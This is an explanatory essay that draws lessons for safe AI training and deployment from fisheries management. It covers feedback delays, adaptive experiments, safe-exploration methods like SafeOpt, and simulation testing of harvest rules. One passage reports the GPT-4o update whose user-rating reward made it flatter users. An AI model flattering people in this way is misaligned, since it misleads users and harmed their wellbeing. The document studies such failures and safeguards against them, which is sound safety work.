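Late cuts are more dangerous when increases come on time, and fishing fleets often follow this pattern, which Ludwig and colleagues call a ratchet. In a run of good years, companies buy more boats and build more processing plants. When conditions return to normal, many jobs and large investments depend on the higher catch, so the industry asks the government for help. The subsidies may be meant to be temporary, but they keep the extra boats fishing. Ludwig and colleagues argue that the industry ends up heavily subsidised and takes too many fish. The idea goes back to Caddy and Gulland (1983), who, according to *Uncertainty in Marine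 Management*, used the term for fishing effort that increases only when fish are abundant.

A rule can create a ratchet if it follows recommended increases more fully than recommended cuts. Brown and colleagues report that Atlantic Canada's groundfish managers used to make half of each cut that scientists recommended, but the whole of each increase. This raises the average catch even if the stock never changes. Suppose the correct quota is always 100 tonnes, but survey errors make the advice alternate between 120 and 80. The quota then alternates between 120 and 100, so the fleet takes an average of 110 tonnes a year. Averaging several surveys would make the advice steadier, but the advice would then rely partly on older data.

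The ratchet also explains why a longer delay can occasionally be safer. Brown and colleagues tried delaying increases as well as cuts. When growth was falling, delays of eight to eleven years led to fewer collapses than slightly shorter ones, because the stock had time to recover before fishing resumed. They thought this unlikely in practice, since delays that affect increases and cuts equally mostly come from gaps between assessments, which are shorter than eight years.

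### Overshoot in a learning system

A reinforcement learning system can overshoot for the same reason a fishery can. Developers commonly teach it a constraint by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each violation. They rarely know in advance how large the penalty has to be, so the training program adjusts a penalty weight, raising it while violations exceed the allowed level and lowering it while they are below that level.

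The weight rises as long as the reports show any excess. If the reports are late, it keeps rising after the system has come within the limit, and the system becomes needlessly cautious. The delay then makes the weight fall for too long, which lets the violations return.

A simple model shows when this happens. Let x be the number of violations above the allowed level, and suppose the system responds to a new weight at once. Let g be the speed of adjustment, meaning the share of the reported excess that the program's changes remove each day. If reports arrive τ days late, then

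x′ = −g × x(t − τ)

This is the equation for the fishery at FMSY, with g in place of F. If reports take ten days, the program can remove at most 3.7 per cent of the excess a day without overshooting. If it removes more than 15.7 per cent a day, each swing is larger than the last.

Control engineers often damp such swings with a second penalty proportional to the latest excess. How well this works depends on the cause of the delay. Suppose reports are immediate but the system learns slowly, making only a tenth of the change its penalty calls for each day, and the weight adjusts at 10 per cent a day. Without the second penalty, violations drop below the limit by 16 per cent of the original excess before they settle. If the second penalty calls for a reduction equal to the latest excess, the excess shrinks by about a tenth a day without overshooting.

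If the system responds at once but the reports are late, the second penalty has much less effect, because even the latest report is old. At best, the swings start to grow at a gτ of 1.82 instead of 1.57. Developers gain more by adjusting the weight slowly or getting reports sooner.

Developers can also give the system a way to account for actions whose effects have not yet appeared. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys methods for machines whose observations or commands arrive late. Most learning algorithms assume that the system sees the present state. Alves Neto finds that when developers ignore a delay, training is often slow, and the system tends to oscillate and explore unsafely.

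Some methods give the system a record of its recent observations and actions along with the newest data. This lets an ordinary algorithm handle the delay, but a longer record means more inputs, so the system needs more experience to learn from them. Networks with a built-in memory can learn which parts of the past to keep, but they are harder to train. Other methods use a model to predict the present state from old measurements, much as fishery scientists project a stock forward to the year a quota will apply. Developers can also train the system under many different delays or add explicit safety constraints.

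Alves Neto lists proofs of stability and learning under large delays among the open problems. The record-keeping approach suits delays that are constant or have a known maximum, such as those of a robot's sensors. It suits a coding agent's mistakes much less well, because one bug may appear within a week and another may stay hidden for a year.

### Harm before discovery

Even a perfectly stable rule cannot correct a fault before anyone knows about it. If a system acts at a steady rate, the expected number of harmful actions before discovery is

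actions per day × share that are harmful × days until discovery

Suppose a coding agent takes 500 actions a day, one in 100,000 actions destroys something important, and nobody notices the loss for 30 days. In that time, a single agent would cause an average of 0.15 such losses, so most developers using one would see nothing wrong. Ten thousand copies would cause an average of 1,500. A delay that is harmless in a small trial can therefore be serious after a wide release, even though the agent is no more likely to make a mistake.

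Feedback on the GPT-4o update came after only a short delay, but the update reached a great many users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports 500 million active users at the time. If only one in a hundred had one conversation a day with the new version, they would have had 20 million conversations in four days. Most were probably harmless, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model's behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Restoring the old version could not undo what users had already done on the new version's advice.

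Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. Part of the problem was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial users' approval was therefore weak evidence that the model was not flattering them. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when they rest on testers' judgement and the other measures look good. Acting on such warnings would sometimes stop a good update, but here it would have prevented the harm.

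Another approach is to wait for feedback before taking the next step. The AI company Anthropic announced an experiment of this kind in November 2026. For 14 days after developing each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes AI more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on using AI models to build their successors. The limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

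Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much such a wait would slow AI development. If the leading company kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Lifland considers the 14-day trial useful practice but wants a wait longer than 90 days.

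The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly people find flaws. The flattery in GPT-4o took about three days to confirm, so a 14-day wait would have been more than enough for a flaw that visible. Suppose people find half of a model's serious flaws in the first 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. They would find 28 per cent in 14 days, 75 per cent in 60 and 88 per cent in 90. Those figures assume that people are using or testing the model in ways that could reveal the flaws. The wait rules out using the model for capabilities research, so a flaw that appears only during that work could stay hidden the whole time unless testers recreate the work under controlled conditions.

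## Can a limit be learned without crossing it?

Waiting for feedback may not reveal a limit, because an actor who stays in one comfortable range may never produce the evidence that would show where the limit is. Walters and Hilborn (1975) raised this problem for fisheries in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*. Managers usually fit a model to past data, calculate the best catch as if the model were true, and hold the stock at the resulting level. Walters and Hilborn warned that this level might not be the best one, and that holding the stock there would produce no data to reveal the mistake.

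Schaefer's equation shows why. Before any catch, the stock's yearly growth per tonne of fish is r(1 − B/K). Plotted against biomass, this is a straight line, and scientists need its slope to work out r and K. The standard error of the slope, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be, is

s / (√n × spread)

where s is the random error in each year's growth figure, n is the number of years, and the spread is the standard deviation of the biomass over those years. For the 1,000-tonne stock, the true slope is −0.0004 per tonne. Suppose s is 0.05. If the biomass varies by only 10 tonnes over ten years, the standard error is 0.0016, four times the slope itself, so the data cannot even show that growth slows as the stock gets larger. If it varies by 150 tonnes, the standard error is about a quarter of the slope. To get the same precision from the steadier stock, managers would have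 to wait 225 times as long.

Walters and Hilborn thought it lucky that most fisheries had already expanded, more or less uncontrolled, until they were obviously overfishing. That history gave scientists data from a wide range of stock sizes. But the data become less reliable with age, because the habitat may have changed and fishing may have altered the stock's genetics.

### Catching less to learn more

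Their own example was sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River. Some of the river's populations have a very large run every fourth year, and the data came from the smaller runs in between. Walters and Hilborn fitted the Ricker curve, a standard formula for how many adult offspring (R) a given number of spawners (S) will produce:

R = S × e^(a − bS)

Here a sets how productive the fish are when there are few of them, and b sets how quickly crowding reduces that productivity. With fish counted in millions, the best fit had a = 1.9 and b = 0.44. On this curve, production falls once there are more than about 2.3 million spawners, which supported the existing practice of keeping their number low.

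Walters and Hilborn thought it equally reasonable that production levels off and never falls. A levelling curve that matches the Ricker curve at one and two million spawners stays within 3 per cent of it in between. But at four million spawners, the Ricker curve predicts 4.6 million offspring and the levelling curve predicts 6.5 million. More years with one or two million spawners would therefore do little to show which curve is right. Their calculations favoured letting more fish spawn, which would help settle the question.

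This experiment meant catching fewer fish. Walters and Hilborn had expected that when a stock's productivity was uncertain, fishing it hard to learn more would often be worthwhile. They found that it was worthwhile only if the best estimate of productivity was already high. Under uncertainty, it was generally better to fish more lightly than the best-fitting curve implied. How hard to fish also depended on how much managers discounted future catches. With no discounting, they would give up any amount of catch now for knowledge that might help in the distant future.

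### The North West Shelf trial

Managers who always act on their current best model and learn from the results practise passive adaptive management. They depend on unplanned events for informative data. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, gives the two world wars as examples, since fishing in the North Sea fell sharply and revealed the effects of lighter fishing. In active adaptive management, managers create such contrasts in fishing pressure on purpose. They list rival models, work out which actions would distinguish between them, and weigh the benefits of the knowledge against the losses they might incur to get it.

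Sainsbury applied this to the North West Shelf of tropical Australia. Taiwanese boats had trawled there since 1972, towing large nets along the seabed. Emperors and snappers, the fish that Australian trappers wanted, had fallen from 40–60 per cent of the fish community by weight to about 10 per cent. Less valuable species had increased, while sponges and other large seabed animals had become scarcer. Emperors appeared in photographs seven times as often where these seabed animals were present.

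This suggested that trawling had destroyed the fish's habitat, but competition between species or simple overfishing could also explain the change. Sainsbury built eight models and gave each the same probability. Six favoured fishing lightly with traps, and the other two favoured fishing about three times as hard. He then calculated the expected value of several strategies, allowing for the chance that Australian trappers would never expand into such a remote area.

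| Strategy | Expected value (millions of Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Continue trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Switch to light trapping at once | 35.4 |
| Continue trawling and surveying for 5 years, then choose | 35.6 |
| Continue trawling and surveying for 10 years, then choose | 29.7 |
| Close the shelf for 2 years, trap for 3, then choose | 37.4 |
| Do the same on half the shelf and trawl the rest | 40.6 |
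| Learn at once which model is right | 45.8 |

Knowing immediately which model was correct would add 10.4 million dollars to the value of the best strategy available without that knowledge. A five-year experiment on half the shelf would capture half of that gain. Surveying while trawling continued would achieve very little, because the models predicted similar results under continued trawling. Experiments longer than five years also did worse, because the extra certainty cost more than it was worth.

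The managers never formally adopted this plan, but the analysis influenced them. They closed part of the shelf to foreign trawling in 1985 and another part in 1987, leaving three areas that were fished differently. Fish increased in the closed areas. In 1988 Australian trawlers unexpectedly moved in, and managers had to restrict them to keep some areas untrawled.

*Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a return to the shelf in 2017. Sponge densities were similar to those of 1963 and higher than in the mid-1990s. Fish biomass had increased widely, especially among species that live around sponges and corals. Total fishing had also fallen, so the increase does not prove that habitat was the cause. One area that was closed to trawling had few sponges. They made up more than 5 per cent of the seabed life at only one of its eight sites,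 compared with over 10 per cent at more than half of the sites from earlier surveys. The overall evidence for recovery is still good, since the sponge catches, the comparison of heavily and lightly trawled areas, and a simulation of trawling since 1959 all support it.

Sainsbury acknowledged that the shelf was unusually suited to an experiment. The fish were short-lived and would respond quickly, the existing fishery was worth little, and its fleet could fish elsewhere. Closing such large areas would not be feasible in many fisheries.

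### An experiment that needed more catch

Both of these experiments reduced fishing. Japan proposed increasing it for southern bluefin tuna, a valuable stock that it managed jointly with Australia and New Zealand. The three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level on record, but their scientists made opposite forecasts of its recovery. Japan piloted an experimental fishing programme in 1998 and planned three more years, with catches on top of its national allocation. Australia and New Zealand took Japan to court over the programme.

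In the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Japan argued that the experiment posed no further threat to the stock and was needed for a more reliable estimate of its potential to recover. Australia and New Zealand replied that the additional catch could endanger the stock's existence. The judges wrote that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. They called for "prudence and caution" and, by 18 votes to 4, held the countries to their last agreed catches: 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand.

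In the order, the judges voted 20 to 2 to let a country continue experimental fishing if the other countries agreed or if the experimental catch counted against its allocation. Japan could therefore change where and when its boats fished to learn more, but could not add to the total risk without consent. This condition is sensible when the experimenter profits from the experiment. But it limits what the experiment can reveal, since a catch within the old total cannot show how the stock would respond to a larger one.

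In 2000 an arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order. The countries later adopted a catch procedure that scientists had tested by simulation.

### SafeOpt, step by step

The judges limited the experiment's total catch because they could not determine its risk. Safe exploration methods calculate the worst outcome of each trial in advance and allow only those whose worst outcome is acceptable. SafeOpt, a well-known example that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, needs a setting already known to be safe, a confidence interval around each measurement, and a limit on how quickly the danger can change from one setting to the next.

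For example, a machine might run at different speeds but have to keep its vibration at or below 10 units. Engineers know that a speed of 20 is safe. They assume that each reading is within 1 unit of the true vibration and that raising the speed by 1 unit adds at most 0.5 units of vibration. The 0.5 is the Lipschitz constant, L.

SafeOpt takes a reading and adds the possible error to get the worst case at that speed. It then divides the remaining room by L to find how much faster the machine can safely go:

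highest safe speed = current speed + (10 − worst case) / L

Suppose the true vibration is 0.2 times the speed, so the real limit is a speed of 50. If the readings happen to be exact and the machine always moves to the highest speed that SafeOpt has certified, the trials go like this:

| Speed | Reading | Worst case | Highest certified speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| 30.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 36.0 |
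| 36.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| 39.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 41.8 |
| 41.8 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 43.1 |

The steps shrink as the machine nears the limit, and the speed never passes 45, where the worst case reaches 10. The remaining gap of 5 is due to imprecise readings. If the errors are random, engineers can average four readings at each speed, which halves the error and lets the machine approach 47.5. Setting L too high means more trials are needed. With L = 1, the machine still approaches 45, but it takes 12 trials instead of five to get within two units of it.

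The full method chooses from settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge the safe set. It tries the one with the most uncertain outcome, which is not always the highest speed. It also needs all its intervals to contain the true values at once. If a hundred intervals each had a separate 95 per cent chance of doing so, at least one would almost certainly miss.

SafeOpt gets its intervals from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every setting, tried or untried. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the same kind of model to control moving systems such as drones. Their interval extends on each side of the prediction by the standard deviation multiplied by

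B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(n/δ))

Here K is a table of how similar the tried settings are, I is the identity matrix, σ is the size of the noise, n is the number of quantities that the model predicts, and δ is the accepted chance that any interval ever fails. The term with the determinant (det) grows as data accumulate, which keeps all the intervals valid together. B is a limit on how irregular the unknown function can be, and engineers have to supply it. With n = 1, lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent raises the last term only from 6.0 to 10.6, before the square root is taken. If B is right, engineers can therefore gain extra confidence with only modestly wider intervals, but no choice of δ can make up for a B that is too small.

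### What a wrong assumption does

Suppose the machine has a resonance, so that its vibration follows the same line up to a speed of 40 and then climbs by 2 units for each unit of speed. The real limit is now 41. The first four readings are the same as before, and SafeOpt certifies a speed of 41.8 after the fourth. The true vibration there is 11.5. The readings showed no sign of the steeper climb because none were taken above a speed of 40.

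Estimating L from the early readings would make this worse. Their slope is only 0.2, and with L = 0.2 the first reading would be enough to certify a jump straight from 20 to 45, where the vibration is 18. Fisheries have the same problem with depensation, because years of data from a healthy stock give little evidence of whether a small one would fail to breed.

A biased instrument is just as dangerous. If the sensor on the machine without the resonance always reads 3 units too low, the certified speed goes from 20 to 36, then 45.6, then 51.4, which is over the limit. Averaging more readings would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, because they all share the error. This happened when northern cod scientists had plenty of data from an increasingly efficient fleet.

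Yang and colleagues proved that safe exploration needs something like the smoothness assumption. A safe zone can grow only if data from inside it improve the model of what lies outside. Without some form of continuity, the next setting could be disastrous however safe the neighbouring ones were. Even with continuity, exploration eventually reaches an equilibrium, where the zone cannot grow without a better model and the model cannot improve without a larger zone. In their tests on standard control problems, the method reached this equilibrium within a few rounds and without any violations.

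SafeOpt can never reach some safe settings. If the machine's vibration peaked at a speed of 55 and then died away, the machine might run well at 70, but SafeOpt could not get there because it could not certify the speeds in between. Prajapat and colleagues accept the same restriction, guaranteeing only that their method will learn enough about the safe behaviours it can reach by gradual changes from known safe ones.

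### Why no learner is safe in every environment

All of this depends on knowing something about the world beforehand. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter showed what can happen to a learner that tries to succeed without such knowledge. Their learners were asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as possible in any environment a computer program could describe.

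If such an agent has never pressed a certain button, its experience so far fits equally well with an environment that rewards pressing the button far more than anything else. An agent that never pressed it would fail in that environment. To succeed in every environment, the agent must therefore try the button at some point, and the same reasoning applies to every other untried action, including those that lead into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concluded that the agent will eventually be destroyed or disabled if its environment makes this possible. The guarantee of optimality still holds in a trap, because all actions there are equally useless and any of them is the best available.

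The proof covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A designer who can rule out some environments may avoid the conclusion. A smoothness assumption, for example, rules out environments where a small change has an enormous effect.

Liaw and Plaut proved that smoothness alone is not enough. In their model, abstaining earns nothing, and smoothness means that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance from a familiar case. Suppose L is 1 and an agent faces 1,000 cases in a row, each at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and smoothness allows either. If the agent always abstains, it may give up 1,000 in total, but if it commits once to find out, it may lose 999, so no strategy does well under both possibilities.

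The other negative result is about agents that commit on the first case without checking how unfamiliar it is. Suppose the distance is 1 with probability a half, 2 with probability a quarter, 4 with probability an eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds half a unit to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If rewards fall steadily with distance, the expected loss from that one commitment is also infinite.

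### Slack, abstaining and asking for help

Designers can escape these results by giving the agent something more to rely on. One option is a fallback that is safer than it needs to be, by a known amount. Suppose a system may cause an average of 1 unit of harm a day, its fallback causes 0.8, and an untested action causes at most 5. If it tries untested actions on a share q of days, the average harm is at most

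0.8(1 − q) + 5q

This stays within 1 as long as q is at most 4.8 per cent, or about one day in 21. If the fallback caused 0.9 units, the maximum q would fall to 2.4 per cent. Liaw and Plaut report that guarantees of this kind generally weaken in proportion as the slack shrinks. The guarantees also require a known maximum for the harm from any one action. If an untested action could do unlimited harm, q would have to be zero.

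Their own method relies on abstaining instead. The agent commits only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that committing does harm. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds left, because a large mistake then adds less to the average loss per round. If the cases all come from one fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per round, compared with the best choices, shrinks towards zero. The method limits the size of the agent's mistakes but does not prevent them, so a designer would have to be sure that the largest possible mistake in the region was tolerable.

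A third option is to give the agent a mentor it can ask for help. In work first released in 2024, Plaut, Zhu and Russell treated the reward in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these chances, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. They proved that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

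The result is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough that an agent could learn it where mistakes were harmless. Then both the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor and its additional risk compared with the mentor can fall towards zero. This requires that what the agent learns about one case also applies to similar cases. A 2025 follow-up paper extended the approach to environments where an action changes which situations come next, including environments where the agent may be unable to return to an earlier situation.

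How often the agent must ask depends heavily on how many features matter. Suppose cases differ in one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent asks whenever a case is more than 0.1 away from every case it has already asked about. It will ask at most ten questions. With 13 features, the number Hedwig's classifier uses, the maximum is ten trillion if the agent skips a question only when a case is within 0.1 of an earlier one on every feature. Real cases cluster, so the actual number would be far smaller. Still, Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their own bound grows similarly with the number of features, and consider it most meaningful when there are few.

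A mentor also has to be right. The engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed worried about bugs that pass review, and an agent that learned from those reviews would learn to repeat the bugs.

Some physical systems may have no fallback or mentor. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) lets the system experiment when it can no longer certify any action as safe. The system tries the action that looks safest under the most optimistic estimate, measures the result and repeats until it can certify one. The proof assumes that a safe action always exists, with some margin, and that the system can measure quickly enough. For example, a vehicle 10 metres from the boundary that approaches at no more than 2 metres a second has at least five seconds before it gets there. If it might need 50 trials, it has to make ten a second. A fishery with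 one decision a year could not use this method.

### Safe exploration from human feedback

These methods mostly assume that an instrument measures the danger. For a chatbot, the measurements often come from people who judge its answers. Training with an adjustable penalty for harmful answers can produce a safe model but allows unsafe versions along the way. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version that produces answers during training to stay within the limits, including the slightly altered versions used only to find out which changes help.

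Training starts from a model known to meet every limit with a margin. People compare pairs of answers and judge whether single answers are acceptable. The method converts the share of favourable judgements into an estimate of the margin. In the usual formula, a share of 50 per cent corresponds to a margin of zero and 73 per cent to a margin of about 1.

It then maximises

helpfulness + η × ln(margin)

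with one such logarithm for each limit, where η is a small constant. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so it pushes the model away from the limit with a force of η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, this force is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. To allow for error, the method uses a cautious estimate of the margin and keeps each training step short enough that even the worst case stays inside. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no version crosses a limit, provided that their smoothness assumptions hold.

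The method behaved this way in a small artificial problem and in a language-model task. The comparison method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best possible helpfulness, so safety during training reduced helpfulness.

The proof also allows for a very large number of human judgements. Its bound grows roughly as

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷

where ε is the accepted shortfall from the best model and d is the number of parameters that training adjusts. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling d multiplies the second by 32. Large language models have billions of parameters, so the bound could not guide the training of a whole model, although the number of judgements needed in practice may be far lower.

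The limits in this method apply to a model's average behaviour, as does the harm limit in the SOOPER method of Wendl and colleagues. A model can stay within such a limit throughout training and still occasionally give a dangerous answer. Occasional rudeness may be acceptable, but developers would need a limit on individual answers for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

### Keeping an error rate by making errors

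Adaptive conformal methods need no smoothness assumption and no model of the world. Gibbs and Candès introduced the approach in 2021 for prediction. A model gives a range that should contain the true value, and the method widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Developers could use the same idea to decide when a coding agent should ask for permission. The rule is

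c(t + 1) = c(t) + g × (q − e(t))

Here c is how permissive the agent is, from 0 (it always asks) to 1 (it never asks). The target error rate is q, e is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and g sets the size of the adjustments. With q at 1 per cent, one error tightens the rule as much as 99 successes loosen it.

After T actions, the average error rate exceeds q by at most (1 + g)/(gT). With g = 0.05 and 10,000 actions, the average error rate is at most about 1.2 per cent. This bound holds for any order of cases and any change in conditions, as long as an agent that always asks makes no errors. SafeOpt has no comparable guarantee when its assumptions fail.

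However, the rule also makes an agent that makes no errors more permissive, until it either makes some or stops asking altogether. If the agent would go wrong more than 1 per cent of the time without asking, its error rate tends to settle near that target, which means about five errors a day at 500 actions a day. That may be worthwhile if each error is an edit that the developer can undo in a few seconds, and the method then finds the right level of caution without anyone having to estimate the limit.

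The errors must also be discovered quickly. If they take 30 days to surface, every action until then counts as a success and adds 0.0005 to c. An agent that started at c = 0.01 would stop asking altogether after about 2,000 actions, or four days, and could then do damage for almost four more weeks before the first report arrived.

For irreparable harm, the only acceptable target is zero. With that target, the rule tightens after an error and never loosens, so the agent cannot use it to learn how much more it could safely do.

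## How can a rule be tested before it is trusted?

Managers can find out how a harvest rule fails by running it on simulated fish stocks, which avoids harming a real one. Fisheries scientists call this management strategy evaluation (MSE). Punt, Butterworth and colleagues report in *Management strategy evaluation* that South Africa was the first country to choose a rule for a working fishery this way, for anchovy and later for sardine.

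Scientists test the whole procedure: the data collection, the analysis, and the rule that turns the result into a quota. Kirkwood and Smith explain in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies* why inspecting the rule isn't enough. A procedure with a buffer and a closure threshold can look cautious and still allow overfishing because the surveys are biased or the assessment model is wrong.

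### How the simulation works

An operating model is one simulated version of the true world, with its fish, its fleet and its surveys. It is normally far more complicated than the assessment model inside the procedure, because it has to include things that the assessment gets wrong. Each simulated year goes like this:

1. The operating model generates survey and catch data from the true stock, with realistic errors.
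2. The procedure analyses the data and sets a quota.
3. The simulated fleet fishes, and may take more or less than the quota.
4. The operating model works out how many fish are left, and the next year begins.

The procedure receives only the data, but the scientists also know the true size of the stock, so they can score the procedure afterwards on how much the fleet caught, how often the stock fell below its limit, and how much the quota changed from year to year.

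The 1,000-tonne stock from the earlier examples can serve as a very simple operating model. Its true biomass is 300 tonnes, but the assessed figure is 400, so the hockey-stick rule sets a quota of 80. If crews take 10 per cent more than that, they catch 88 tonnes, slightly more than the surplus of 84, so the stock ends the year at 296 tonnes. If the same errors recur every year, the stock settles at about 294 tonnes and yields 83 tonnes a year. If the data were perfect and crews kept to the quota, it would settle at 500 tonnes and yield 100.

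That assessment is wrong by a third every year, but the procedure might still pass because it keeps the stock above the 200-tonne limit and delivers five sixths of the maximum yield. MSE evaluates results like these, so an inaccurate model is acceptable if the rest of the procedure compensates for its errors. A more accurate model could do worse if it were paired with a rule that reacted too slowly.

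A real test also includes random variation, so scientists repeat each scenario many times. If the true risk of crossing a limit is 5 per cent, an estimate from 100 runs will typically fall between 3 and 7 per cent, and one from 1,000 runs between 4.3 and 5.7 per cent. Extra runs make the estimate of the simulated risk more precise, but they can't show that the simulation is realistic.

That is why scientists use many operating models. If the range of models is wide enough, no procedure will pass in all of them, because, as Kirkwood and Smith point out, someone can nearly always think of a model in which a given procedure fails. Scientists have to judge how credible each model is, and this judgement can decide the result. For example, a rule might have a 2 per cent risk of crossing the limit in nine operating models and a 40 per cent risk in a tenth. If all ten count equally, the average risk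 is 5.8 per cent and the rule fails a 5 per cent standard. If the tenth gets a weight of 1 per cent, the average is 2.4 per cent and the rule passes.

Kirkwood and Smith recommend guidelines that rank hypotheses by the evidence for them. Data on the same species in the same region count most, followed by data on a similar species or another region, then data on any species, and then theory alone. The ranking helps, although people can still disagree about which species are similar.

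### A catch algorithm for whales

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) used to set catch limits from its scientists' best estimate of each whale stock. Those estimates often relied on catch rates, which scientists came to distrust, partly because they are not proportional to the number of whales. Biuw and Øien (2026) describe this history in their advice on Norway's minke whales, *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, partly because its scientists could not agree on safe catches. The scientists then spent more than eight years developing a new procedure (IWC, *The 'moratorium'*).

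The procedure's main task was to keep the risk of depleting a stock below 54 per cent of its carrying capacity acceptably low. It could aim for large and stable catches only after meeting that condition. If it estimated that a stock was below 54 per cent, it had to set the catch at zero.

The scientists tested five competing procedures. Each trial simulated 100 years of management, and they repeated each scenario at least 100 times. In the mildest trials, the whales followed conventional population models and the surveys were unbiased. Some harder trials supplied wrong data, such as inaccurate records of past catches or surveys whose bias changed over time. In others, the whales bred differently from what the procedures assumed, epidemics struck, or the environment steadily deteriorated.

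The scientists recorded the lowest population at which each procedure still allowed a catch. They also compared how long a depleted stock took to recover with how long it would have taken without whaling. The second measure matters because a procedure might mistakenly allow a catch that is too small to slow the recovery much.

All five procedures performed satisfactorily. They differed much more when the data or the assumed biology were wrong than in the mild trials, and because all five were cautious by design, nobody could have predicted these differences from the rules alone. A more realistic internal model did not necessarily help. The winning procedure, by Justin Cooke, used a simplified population model and automatically lowered the catch when its estimate was imprecise. According to *A note on tuning the Catch* (2008), its algorithm multiplies the reported error of each survey estimate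 by four. For the newest approved estimate of minke whales in the north-east Atlantic, Biuw and Øien give a reported error of 17 per cent, and the algorithm would treat this error as about 69 per cent.

The test results apply only to the procedure that the scientists simulated. Norway, which objected to the moratorium and so isn't bound by it, uses the algorithm under its own rules. It also lets whalers carry unused quota forward within a six-year period. The IWC's scientists concluded from earlier simulations that this was sustainable within each small management area. But they have not simulated what Norway does, which is to pool the quotas of several areas and carry forward the unused total. By 2026 the unused quota had grown to 724 whales, more than the yearly base quota of 664, so the advised maximum was 1,388. Whalers caught only 429 in 2025, so the practice has probably done little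 harm. Norway's marine research institute has asked for new simulations and suggested considering changes before the next base quota takes effect in 2028.

The IWC accepted the procedure but agreed to keep the moratorium until it had an inspection scheme. Talks on that scheme were deadlocked in 2006.

### Southern bluefin tuna under a tested rule

Southern bluefin tuna is a better test of whether a rule tested in simulation works at sea. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) reports that, for almost a decade, uncertainty in the stock assessments had made it hard for the fishing countries to agree on a quota. The court case over Japan's experimental fishing dates from this period. In 2002 the countries' joint body, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), began work on a procedure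 that would set in advance how the quota should change in response to new data.

CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* says that the commission's scientists recommended the first version of the procedure in July 2011, and that the procedure guided quotas from 2012 to 2020. The stock grew from about 5 per cent of its original spawning biomass in 2010 to about 20 per cent in 2020.

Its successor, the Cape Town Procedure, has guided quotas since 2021. CCSBT's *Non-Technical Summary of the Cape Town Procedure* explains how it combines three kinds of data:

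- **Young fish.** Scientists take DNA from two-year-olds, release them and look for the same fish in later catches. If the five-year average falls below a fixed lower bound, this part of the formula reduces the quota, and if the average is above an upper bound, it raises the quota. Between the bounds it does nothing.
- **Catch rates.** The procedure compares the average for the last four years of the Japanese longline fishery with another pair of bounds.
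- **Adults.** Scientists search DNA samples for parents, offspring and half-siblings. The fewer adults there are, the more relatives a sample contains. A simple model turns these matches into a trend, and the procedure compares the trend with the growth needed to reach the rebuilding target.

The formula multiplies the current quota by one number that combines all three. A misleading catch rate therefore has less influence than it did for northern cod. The quota changes every three years by between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

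The CCSBT's scientists tuned the procedure to give an even chance of rebuilding the stock to 30 per cent of its original level by 2035. The 2026 assessment estimates the stock at 28 per cent, with a range of 21 to 37, up from 23 per cent in the 2023 assessment. CCSBT now expects the stock to reach the target by 2028. CCSBT had to postpone its decision on the 2027 to 2029 quota from 2025 to 2026, when members agreed on 23,647 tonnes a year. This is an increase of 3,000 tonnes, the most the procedure allows.

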